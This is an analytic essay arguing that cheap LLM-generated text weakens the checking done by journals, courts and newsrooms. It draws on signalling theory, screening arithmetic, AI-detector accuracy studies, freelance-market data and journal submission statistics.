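# Cheap AI-Generated Text and the Institutions That Verify Knowledge: The Argument, the Evidence and a Comparison with Misaligned-AI Catastrophe

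## What verifying institutions do, and what cheap text changes

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write fluent text on request. They have made it easy to produce a document that looks like a research paper, a legal brief or a news report, but checking whether it is true or sound still takes time from someone who knows the subject. Some researchers argue that this difference in effort is slowly weakening the institutions people rely on for knowledge, because those institutions keep issuing papers, judgments and reports while the people inside them check each one less. An older and better-known worry is that an AI system with aims of its own could cause a catastrophe.

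Science, courts and journalism are the main examples of verifying institutions. People trust their statements because somebody checks them before or after publication.

### Why people rely on what they cannot check

Most of what an educated person believes depends on other people's work. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), a paper in the philosophy of knowledge, opens by listing beliefs of this kind that Hardwig held, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

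According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Plato and Locke both ranked testimony below other sources of belief because the hearer does not check the report and depends on the reliability and sincerity of others, often strangers. Hardwig replies that a layperson can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. But the layperson's reasons are then about the expert (she did the inquiry, she knows the field) and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. So a chain of trust has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Adding people to the chain, for example by asking a second expert about the first, does not help if nobody at the end has examined the evidence.

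Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig notes that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something seems wrong with it. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Many of the authors could not have said how the team arrived at a given number in the article.

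Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, also treats justification as shared across a community, and fears that people who take reliable answers from an LLM will stop holding the reasons themselves. That worry is about understanding, whereas the argument about cheap text requires only that somebody at the end of the chain did the check.

### One item through each institution

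When a journal receives a manuscript reporting a new experiment, an editor reads enough of it to decide whether it deserves review. If it does, the editor asks two or three researchers in the same field to referee it. The journal or a university pays for the editor's time, but most referees work unpaid, using their own time or their employers'.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, writes that a careful referee has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, identify unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, and judge the methods. A referee can often form a first view of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. Judging its validity (whether the evidence supports the claims) takes longer. A paper's authors have something like a web of claims and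 evidence in mind and turn it into a story. The referee, and every later reader who wants to check the paper, has to rebuild that web.

Even a careful referee does not check the laboratory work itself. She trusts that the authors followed the procedure they describe and that the data are what the instruments recorded. She usually also trusts that the papers in the reference list exist and support the sentences that cite them. The editor relies on her report, and readers rely on the editor's decision.

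Courts rely on opposing lawyers for much of their checking. Suppose a lawyer in a common-law country, where earlier judgments bind or guide later ones, files a brief that cites an old decision in her client's favour. Her client pays for the hours she spends reading it. In United States federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief also certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. The opposing lawyer, whose own client pays for the work, looks the decision up and has a strong reason to tell the judge if she has misstated it. The judge or a law clerk then reads the authorities that matter to the ruling, at taxpayers' expense.

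Hardly anyone checks every citation. Judges rely on the professional duty of the lawyer who cites a decision and on the opposing lawyer's self-interest in finding mistakes. If the opponent has no lawyer, or can't afford the hours, only the court's own staff are left to check. The work involved also depends on what is being checked. A database search shows in about a minute whether a decision exists, which is enough to expose a fabricated citation (a reference to a paper, case or quotation that does not exist). To find out whether a real decision supports the point, somebody who knows the law has to read it.

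In a newsroom, the publisher pays for most of the checking, and there is less time to do it. Suppose a reader sends in a document suggesting that a local company hid a failed safety test. The reporter asks where the document came from, looks for a second, independent source, and asks the company to respond to the allegation. An editor questions the reporter, and a lawyer may read the story if the claim is damaging. Some magazines also employ fact-checkers who call the sources again. The editor has often not met the sources and relies on the reporter's notes, and readers cannot check an unnamed source themselves.

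Before any of that, someone has to decide whether the tip is worth an afternoon. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how hard false news articles are to check, describes journalists and fact-checkers as doing triage with limited time, labour and money. It scores articles on features these staff look for, including how specific the claims are, how much harm would follow if people believed them, and how authoritative the source appears. A convincing fake can score well on all of these, and checking it takes time from other stories even if it is never published. This last point is an inference, because the study scored texts and did not observe a newsroom choosing between stories.

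### The argument in four steps

Ma makes the case for science. Stated generally, so that it covers courts and journalism too, it runs:

1. Generation cost, meaning the time, skill and money needed to produce a text that looks like a serious contribution, has fallen sharply.
2. Verification cost, meaning the time, skill and money needed to find out whether what such a text says is true or sound, has fallen less.
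3. Verifying institutions relied on the old ratio between the two costs.
4. So less checking now stands behind each item that they certify.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is more open to question because LLMs can check text as well as write it. Ma points to benchmarks on which automated systems catch far too few of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts to serve as a filter. For news, Huang and colleagues found that a false article cost an average of 1.45 US cents to generate across seven LLMs and 17.86 cents to check using an AI agent with web search, about twelve times as much. The ratio of checking cost to generation cost ran from under 4 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest. Nearly all of that spread came from the cost of generation, since checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article.

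These figures exclude human labour. A critic could cite them against the argument, since eighteen cents is a trivial price for a check if an editor can rely on the answer. But the agent could search only public sources, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished records, which are the ones that take a reporter hours to check.

The third premise, in Ma's version, is that the work of writing a plausible paper used to keep many weak papers from being submitted. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. Suppose a journal's referees can give 1,000 hours a year in total. Each manuscript gets five hours if there are 200 and two and a half if there are 400. The journal could avoid this drop by recruiting more referees, rejecting more manuscripts without review, or finding a quicker way to check them. Step 4 follows only if institutions do too little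 of this, which is an empirical question whose answer could differ for a journal, a court and a newspaper. Review could also get worse without any rise in submissions, because if careless work now reads like careful work, referees may spend the same hours checking the wrong things.

### Thinning, sudden failure and disinformation

Thinning is the gradual onset of the condition in step 4. An institution keeps its procedures and its output but does less real checking of each item. A thinning journal still sends manuscripts out, collects its two reports and publishes on schedule, so readers see no difference on the page. That makes thinning hard to detect and easy to allege without proof. In Hardwig's terms, the layperson's reasons for trusting the expert look as good as ever, but fewer chains of trust end with someone who checked the claim.

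In a sudden failure, an institution quickly stops functioning or people quickly stop believing it. Examples are a court that halts new cases because its staff cannot process the filings, and a newspaper that loses its readers within weeks of a fabrication scandal. Thinning might end in sudden failure, or it might go on for decades without ever producing a crisis.

Neither condition requires anyone to intend to deceive. Cheap text does help people spread deliberate disinformation, but a tired researcher who lets an LLM draft the literature review, and misses that two of the references do not exist, also contributes to thinning without meaning to mislead anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, makes a similar point about what it calls epistemic erosion, society's declining ability to tell fact from fiction. It says that some of this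 erosion comes from people who pollute the information supply on purpose, and that some could come from ordinary decisions, such as a news organisation under budget pressure turning to AI-generated copy. The chapter describes how such a decline might happen but does not measure one.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Grey and Segerie distinguish misalignment risks from misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm, and from systemic risk, in which the interaction between AI systems and social institutions causes harm even if every system works as designed. Thinning is a systemic risk because an LLM can cause it by writing exactly what its user asked for. In the terms Grey and Segerie take from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others, it is also accumulative rather than decisive.

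### How AI-text detectors work and err

Much of the evidence on how far LLM text has spread comes from AI-text detectors, software that estimates from wording whether an LLM wrote a text. Several research groups use Pangram, a commercial detector. The company's own *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) says that developers train the program on human texts and LLM texts that closely match them in content, so the two differ mainly in style. They then run it on a large pool of human writing, collect the texts it wrongly flags, have LLMs produce matching versions of those, and train it again with these harder examples. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how Pangram classifies a document by splitting it into segments, giving each a probability of being AI-generated, and combining the probabilities into a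 label.

The best detectors now make few mistakes on text that is wholly human or wholly machine-made. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the detector Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. One co-author works at Pangram, though the group also found that several general-purpose LLMs did about as well with a simple prompt.

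Human work that an LLM has reworded is much harder to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 LLM versions rewrite abstracts that a journal published before ChatGPT existed. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it classified between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites as fully human, depending on the LLM version. A wrongly flagged author has to contest the verdict, while a missed rewrite can shift the burden to referees who assume that the text reflects its authors.

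Some disagreements are about definitions. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that an LLM had lightly edited, and a rival product, GPTZero, flagged 38–49%. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether light editing counts as AI writing. Researchers also have to decide whether a "mixed" label counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that false positives are very rare when only the "AI" label counts, but much more common when "mixed" counts too. In the newspaper study, the two products disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles, and Pangram labeled 108 of those as AI while GPTZero labeled them as human.

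A reported share of AI text is therefore an estimate. Suppose LLMs wrote a true share *s* of some collection, and a detector catches a fraction *t* of those texts and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the human ones. The share it reports is

*q* = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

When *f* is close to zero, *q* is roughly *s* × *t*, so misses make the reported share lower than the true share. At the highest and lowest catch rates Nakajima and Mizuno measured, a reported 10% would mean a true share of about 11% if every author had used the version Pangram caught most often, and about 50% if every author had used the one it caught least often. Researchers who survey published papers cannot observe which versions the authors used, and the mix changes as new versions come out.

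## How the effort of writing served as a filter

The argument about AI-generated text assumes that the effort of writing used to keep much weak material from reaching editors and judges. Economists have a theory of when effort can sort people this way and when it stops doing so.

### When a cost carries information

A costly signal is a feature that indicates quality because weak contributors find it harder to produce. The standard account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which concerns an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can see their education, which takes money, time and effort. Spence's critical assumption is that more capable people need to spend less of these to get the same education. If everyone had to spend the same amount, applicants facing the same wage offers would all choose the same level of education,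 and the employer would learn nothing from it.

In his numerical example, each applicant in the first group is worth 1 to the employer and each in the second is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs someone in the first group *y* and someone in the second *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a bar, *b*, and 1 to everyone else. Education short of the bar or beyond it doesn't raise the wage, so each applicant chooses either none or *b*. Reaching the bar raises the wage by 1, so the first group stays out if *b* is more than 1 and the second group gets the education if *b* is less than 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

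Now suppose education becomes ten times cheaper for both groups. With the bar at 1.5, the first group can clear it at a cost of 0.15 and gain 1 in wages, so everyone clears it. The employer then pays 2 for workers who are worth 1.5 on average if the groups are the same size. Raising the bar to somewhere between 10 and 20 would restore the sorting, because education still costs the second group half as much as the first. So a fall in cost for everyone does no lasting harm if the evaluator can demand more of the same thing.

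That solution is hard to apply to text. Once an LLM can write a paper that reads as well as the best human ones, an editor can't ask for better prose. And if writing takes almost no effort for anybody, the difference in effort between strong and weak contributors becomes too small for any realistic standard to separate them. The editor would have to ask for something that weak contributors still find hard to supply, such as the original data.

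After each round of hiring, Spence's employer also sees how people with a given education perform and adjusts what he offers the next applicants. If he overpays for a worthless certificate, he will find out fairly soon, but a journal editor may not discover a mistake as quickly, because scientists rarely repeat each other's experiments. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, predicts that readers and editors who go on trusting fluent prose will make more mistakes, though nobody has tested how quickly they adjust. He expects the link between good writing and good evidence to weaken towards zero. It would turn negative only if authors with weak evidence took up LLMs more than others did, although one analysis of preprints has reported a negative link.

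### A free filter and a limit on checking

Ma applies the idea of a costly signal to science. Producing a paper, a review or a survey used to take time, expertise, data, analysis and revision, so having written one was itself a sign of seriousness. No journal designed or paid for this filter, but peer review, citation and journal prestige all sorted the work that got through it. Ma argues that they lose much of their power to separate good work from bad once writing takes less time and effort.

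On this view, the system can get worse even if nobody behaves worse. Unsound papers have always existed, and referees may be as careful as ever. Ma therefore treats the problem as one of relative effort more than of bad actors. Better LLMs would not be enough to solve it, because people who want publications can keep using worse ones as long as plausible text gets them published.

Ma also gives a condition for a system of this kind to keep working: the cost of verifying one item, multiplied by the number of items, has to stay within what the community can supply. In symbols,

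*v* × *N* ≤ *C*,

where *v* is the verification cost per item, *N* the number of items and *C* the total capacity for checking. Recruiting referees raises *C*, and a quicker method lowers *v*. Checking each item less also lowers *v*, and that is thinning. An editor who rejects more papers at a glance keeps *N* down for the referees, but the glance is itself a check, and it has errors of its own. Each unsound paper that gets through goes on using up the checking time of later readers for years.

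The condition helps show what could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that anything has. Ma's position paper doesn't estimate *C* for any field or measure how many weak papers the effort of writing used to deter. The second number matters most for the claim that this effort was a hidden filter.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verifying the result takes human time and experience, which keep the cost of verification from falling below a certain level. The range of work that AI systems can do therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. Human verification becomes the scarce input and limits how much of the output anyone can safely use.

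Catalini and colleagues use these two costs to divide tasks into four kinds. Some tasks, such as producing chat answers, images and short pieces of code, are cheap to automate and also cheap to verify, because a person can judge the results in seconds. They think that is why these products spread first. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". (The other two kinds are hard to automate, with or without affordable verification.) A long empirical paper drafted by an LLM seems to belong in the risk zone.

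In that zone, firms have a reason to release unverified work, because they keep the gain while other people bear most of the harm from errors. An author who submits an unchecked manuscript is in much the same position. She gets the publication if it succeeds and loses very little if it fails, because the referees are the ones who spend hours reviewing it.

Catalini and colleagues also give a reason why checking capacity could shrink. People learn to verify work by doing routine versions of it when they are junior. If AI takes over those tasks, fewer people will acquire the judgment needed to check work, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". For journals, that would mean fewer good referees in ten or twenty years. These predictions come from a theoretical model that assumes checking will stay limited by human time, which would be false if LLMs became reliable checkers.

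The time needed for checking also limits a single careful author. Fourie imagines a researcher with forty hours to work on a paper's argument. If each new version takes seven hours to write and one hour to check against the evidence, she can test five versions. If an LLM cuts the writing to one hour, she can test twenty. Even if writing took no time, she could test only forty. An author who skips the checking doesn't have this limit, which is a reason to expect that the extra submissions LLMs make possible will be worse on average than the old ones.

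### An illustrative screening calculation

In a hypothetical example, a journal or conference receives 1,000 submissions in a year, of which 300 are sound. Its check passes 90% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. The 10% is its false acceptance rate. It therefore accepts 270 sound papers and 70 unsound ones, so 79% of what it publishes is sound.

Suppose writing then takes much less effort, and the venue receives another 1,000 papers, all unsound. If the referees are as accurate as they were the previous year, the venue accepts the same 270 sound papers but now accepts 170 unsound ones, and the sound share falls to 61%.

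In practice the referees might have no more hours than before, so they would have half as much time for each paper. Suppose the hurried check passes 85% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. The venue then accepts 255 sound papers and 340 unsound ones, so 43% of what it publishes is sound.

| Case | Submissions (sound / unsound) | Pass rates (sound / unsound) | Accepted (sound / unsound) | Sound share |
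|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 / 700 | 90% / 10% | 270 / 70 | 79% |
| Worse mix, same accuracy | 300 / 1,700 | 90% / 10% | 270 / 170 | 61% |
| Worse mix, hurried check | 300 / 1,700 | 85% / 20% | 255 / 340 | 43% |
| Double volume, old mix, same accuracy | 600 / 1,400 | 90% / 10% | 540 / 140 | 79% |
| Double volume, old mix, hurried check | 600 / 1,400 | 85% / 20% | 510 / 280 | 65% |

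The fall from 79% to 43% has two causes. The mix of submissions changes, and overloaded referees become less accurate because they have less time. The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of overload by doubling the number of papers while keeping their average quality the same. The share of sound papers doesn't fall if referees stay as accurate as before, but it drops to 65% if they become less accurate.

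Odds make it easier to compare the two causes. The ratio of sound to unsound papers among those accepted equals the ratio among those submitted, multiplied by the pass rate for sound papers and divided by the false acceptance rate. This ratio starts at 300/700 × 90/10, or about 3.9 sound papers for each unsound one. The worse mix of submissions cuts the first fraction to 41% of its original value, and the hurried check cuts the second to 47%. In this example, then, each does about the same damage, and together they lower the ratio to 0.75.

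To get back to 79% with the new submissions, while still passing 90% of the sound papers, the venue would have to let through no more than 70 of the 1,700 unsound ones, a false acceptance rate of about 4%. Its check would have to be much more accurate than before, even though its referees have half the time for each paper.

The 85% and 20% are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If halving the time only moved the rates to 88% and 12%, the sound share would be 56%, and most of the fall would come from the change in the mix of submissions. Such a venue would gain little from extra referees who only restored the old accuracy. It would gain more by discouraging weak submissions or finding a check more accurate than the old one.

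### What happened to application letters

Signal loss is easier to measure in hiring than in publishing, because an employer soon finds out whether the person hired could do the work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used the internal records of Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

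The researchers had an LLM score each letter on nine criteria. Five, which counted double, measured how closely the letter addressed the particular job. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. A letter that was nearly a copy of another by the same worker scored zero on the first five. In a small subset, the LLM's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. The researchers also used click records to measure the time between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

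Employers could learn something about a worker from even that small effort. Before ChatGPT, letters that took longer to write scored higher, even among letters by the same person. Hired workers with better letters were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter that was one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of $25.67.

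By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85, and the score no longer predicted a five-star result, though the time a worker spent applying still did. So careful applicants still did better work, but their letters told employers much less about which applicants were careful. The website had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and letters written with it scored an average of 11.88 out of 18, compared with 5.16 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among users of the tool, those who spent longer had lower scores.

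The number of applications also rose, from an average of 29 per job before ChatGPT to 63 after it. Employers seriously considered only about 17 of them, up from about 12, judging by clicks and rankings. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of applications, up from 13%.

Galdin and Silbert also fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers saw no letters, only prices, reputations and other visible characteristics. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market in 2024 had not gone that far, since a better letter still helped a worker somewhat.

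The measured changes are before-and-after comparisons, and LLMs may have affected the jobs as well as the letters. Galdin and Silbert also note that Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) found evidence against the signalling account in similar markets. But the value of a letter began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and fell further once the site had its own writing tool, as one would expect if easier writing caused the decline.

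The loss of a signal can do harm without causing a visible decline. The share of jobs for which employers made a hire was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99% of its earlier level. LLMs may have hidden some of the damage by helping weaker workers finish. Even in the simulation, the total value of the market to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer had to spend time on letters and partly because wages fell along with the ability of those hired. Journal readers have no such compensation, because they rely on a paper whether or not it is sound and don't pay less for a worse one.

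### Whether the old filter was worth having

Critics of the argument can reply that the effort of writing was never a very good filter. Paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake or worthless manuscripts, were getting papers into journals long before ChatGPT. A mill could reuse templates and skip the experiments, so producing a plausible paper probably took it less effort than it took an honest laboratory. This reversed Spence's condition, since the signal was easiest to produce for people with no real research behind it. Ma grants that paper mills can exploit any system that rewards plausible work and makes checking laborious.

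This shows that the filter let some bad papers through, but not how many it stopped. Researchers who had a weak result and didn't want to pay a mill still had to spend weeks writing it up, and some presumably didn't bother. LLMs remove that obstacle and also make the mills' work cheaper. Estimating how many papers this adds requires data on submissions.

The filter was also unfair, because the effort of writing depended on the author's first language, which has nothing to do with the quality of the evidence. Fourie cites a survey of researchers in eight countries by Amano and colleagues (2023), which found that non-native English speakers spend more time reading and writing in English than native speakers do. Among researchers who had published one paper in English, rejections that authors blamed on their English were about two and a half times as common for those from countries with moderate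 or low English proficiency as for native speakers.

A test that takes effort to pass can leave even the people who pass it worse off. In Spence's example with equal groups, an employer who could not tell anyone apart would pay everybody 1.5. If the higher wage requires an education level of 1.5, the more capable group earns 2 but spends 0.75 on education, which leaves 1.25, and the other group gets 1. Both groups would be better off without the signal. This objection is weaker for journals, because readers use a journal's sorting to decide what to believe, whereas the sorting in Spence's example creates nothing of value.

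Experiments support part of the complaint about fairness. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) found that employers and investors screened job applications and start-up pitches 4–9% less accurately when the senders had access to ChatGPT. But screening became more accurate for senders from non-English-speaking countries. In the paper's model, whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how AI changes the signals that experts send compared with those of non-experts. Where poor English had been hiding good candidates, ChatGPT made them easier to judge.

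The Freelancer.com study suggests that the useful part of writing effort may be separate from the unfair part. Before ChatGPT, employers there were willing to pay more for letters that engaged with the particular job, but not measurably more for letters that met general criteria such as clear English and a professional tone. If science works in a similar way, a journal could ignore a second-language author's grammar and lose little information. But LLMs reduce both kinds of effort. The tool that corrects her English can also give someone who has not read the literature an introduction that seems to engage with it closely.

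How much a venue loses therefore depends on who the newcomers are. In the illustrative calculation, all 1,000 extra papers were unsound. Suppose the effort of writing had also kept out 100 sound papers by researchers who write English slowly, and these now arrive too. At the original accuracy, the venue accepts 360 sound papers and 170 unsound ones. That makes 68% of accepted papers sound instead of 61%, and readers get 90 more sound papers than they had before LLMs. With the hurried check, half of the accepted papers are unsound. To keep the sound share at 79% with the original check, about 430 sound papers would have to arrive with the 1,000 unsound ones, making the new submissions as good on average as the existing ones.

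The filter that replaces writing effort may be no fairer. On Freelancer.com, employers who could learn less from letters gave more weight to the site's reputation score, which is based mostly on a worker's past record there. Employers valued an improvement of one standard deviation in that score as much as a price cut of $27.96 before ChatGPT and $46.24 in 2024. Yet Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. If editors respond to easily generated prose by relying more on an author's name and university, a researcher who no longer loses out because of her English may instead lose out because she works at a little-known institution.

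## Science: more manuscripts, and polished prose that no longer signals quality

Journals rarely let outsiders study the manuscripts they receive, so the largest studies of how LLMs affect scientific writing use preprints, which authors post on public servers before peer review. Preprints are useful here because referees have not yet rejected the weak ones.

### Output on the preprint servers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (life sciences).

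The researchers built their own detector by having GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI model) rewrite abstracts from before 2023, which served as samples of human writing, and comparing how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They classed later abstracts as LLM-assisted if their vocabulary looked more like the rewrites. An author became an "adopter" in the month of their first preprint that passed a threshold. The researchers then compared adopters' monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly for other reasons.

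LLM adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. If LLMs save time on writing, the gain should be larger for people who write English slowly, and it was. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and by 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The figures on SSRN were 88.9% and 46.2%. Names and employers are only a rough guide to first language.

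Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown causation. People choose when to start using an LLM, and some may start because they have more papers to write. The way the study dates adoption is also a problem. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts by people who never use LLMs. Someone who posts one paper in a year has a 5% chance of being labelled an "adopter", and someone who posts six has a 26% chance. Authors are therefore more likely to get the label during a productive stretch, which can then look like an effect of the LLM.

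*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of research on this subject, reports that critics tested for this problem with simulations and placebo tests, and found similar increases after "adoption" even when LLM use had no effect. LLMs may still save time, but this method can't show how much. The gap between language groups doesn't settle the matter either, because research output from Asia was already growing fast before ChatGPT. So the percentages are weak evidence for how many papers LLMs have added. They also come from models that are now several generations old, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect newer ones to have larger effects.

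### Complex prose and weak papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether sophisticated writing still goes with good research. They measured it with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula that uses only the length of sentences and words:

*Reading Ease* = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

They reversed the sign so that a higher number meant more complex prose. Their proxy for quality was whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

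Among preprints with no sign of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, and this held on all three servers. The relationship reversed for LLM-assisted preprints. The reversal remained when the researchers controlled for field and month, and when they used other measures such as syllables per word or promotional language.

Publication by a fixed date is a crude measure of quality, since a preprint from the spring of 2024 had very little time to get through review. The researchers therefore ran a second check, using 28,000 referee reports on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reports even for papers it rejects. More complex writing went with higher referee scores for papers written without LLM assistance, but with lower scores for LLM-assisted papers.

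The negative link fits Fourie's suggestion that authors with weak evidence might take up LLMs more often than others. Alternatively, the complexity of LLM-assisted abstracts may partly reflect how much of the LLM's wording the author left unchanged, so that the most complex abstracts come from the least careful authors. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

An editor usually doesn't know which manuscripts are LLM-assisted. Complex prose is a mildly good sign for some of the papers she receives and a bad sign for others, and the more even the mix, the less she can infer from the prose. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of gloss" while the argument underneath "isn't quite there".

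The same study's findings on what authors cite are more encouraging. It used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to see what changed after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing began to open books 26.3% more often, and they also opened newer and less-cited papers. Adopters also cited 11.9% more books, and their references were about four and a half months newer and no better known than before. These results are evidence against some researchers' fear that LLMs would send everyone to the same well-known papers.

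The count is not evidence that authors read what they cite. The researchers matched references against two large citation databases, so they would probably have missed any fabricated citations.

### What one journal received

The best data on submissions come from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), four of its editors report on all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and on 10,389 referee reports, 79% of the total. They used the detector Pangram, mostly on abstracts, to estimate how much of each text was AI-written, from 0 to 100%. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, heavy AI use in the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout, though individual papers varied a lot.

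The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The editors call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but just over half of it came after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. If submissions were already rising during 2023, the increase since the release is larger than 42%. But submissions had been climbing for years before LLMs, so some of the increase would have come anyway. For comparison, submissions rose 20% with the COVID-19 pandemic.

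Other venues have grown too. Gartenberg and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose by 75% between 2023 and 2025. Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, writes that submissions are outpacing the capacity for peer review, although her employer, Silverchair, sells the software that journals use to handle them. arXiv has started to cap how many papers one person may submit, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*

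After ChatGPT's release, *Organization Science* received fewer abstracts with little or no AI writing. The number with more AI writing rose by enough to offset that fall and account for the whole increase in submissions. The editors conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the growth. This goes a bit further than the data, because some people who submitted AI-written manuscripts would have written and submitted the same paper without AI, and nobody knows how many. Thiel (2026), in *In defense of more and better AI*, offers other interpretations of the analysis and argues that AI is not the root of every problem in academic publishing.

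A comparison between business schools suggests that LLMs add the most papers where universities reward researchers for the number they publish. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas introduced a ranking of business schools by how much they publish in a list of prominent journals, and some schools then began to publish much more in them. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school rose by about 0.1 more in the first group than in the second, or roughly one extra paper per school each year. All of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. The effect was smaller and less certain when the researchers excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and they call their measure of incentives noisy.

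### How the AI-heavy papers fared

The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. The last column gives the share of all submissions in each row that received an invitation to revise, the usual step before acceptance.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
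| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI made no clear difference, since the gap between the first two rows in invitations to revise could be due to chance. Papers with scores above 30% made up a quarter of submissions, 18% of the papers that went to referees, and 11% of those that the editors invited to revise. The 11% figure will probably rise somewhat, because the counts imply that about a third of the refereed papers in the bottom row had no recorded outcome yet, compared with 6% in the top row.

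Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the editors recognised these papers as AI-written and rejected them for that reason. They also found that the AI score no longer predicted rejection when they compared papers by the same author. Authors who use AI heavily may therefore write weaker papers anyway, and the LLM may not have made any given paper worse. Editors might also be reacting to who the author is. The explanation makes little difference to the journal, because its mix of submissions has got worse either way, at least by its editors' standards, as in the screening calculation.

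The journal's abstracts have also become harder to read. Their average Flesch score was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Gartenberg and colleagues treat this as a decline in the quality of writing, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues used the inverted score as a measure of sophistication. The two studies also found opposite patterns. At *Organization Science*, easier prose went with slightly fewer rejections at the first stage, but among preprints written without LLMs, harder prose did better. The fields and outcomes differ, so both findings may be right, but the score can't be a general measure of good writing. In both studies, experts thought less of papers in which the LLM seemed to have done most to shape the prose.

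Authors who write English as a second language seem to have gained little at this journal. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were about 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review, and using AI did not measurably narrow that gap. If AI has brought in sound papers that the language barrier used to keep out, some may be among the extra preprints from Asia, but there is no sign of them in the journal's first decisions.

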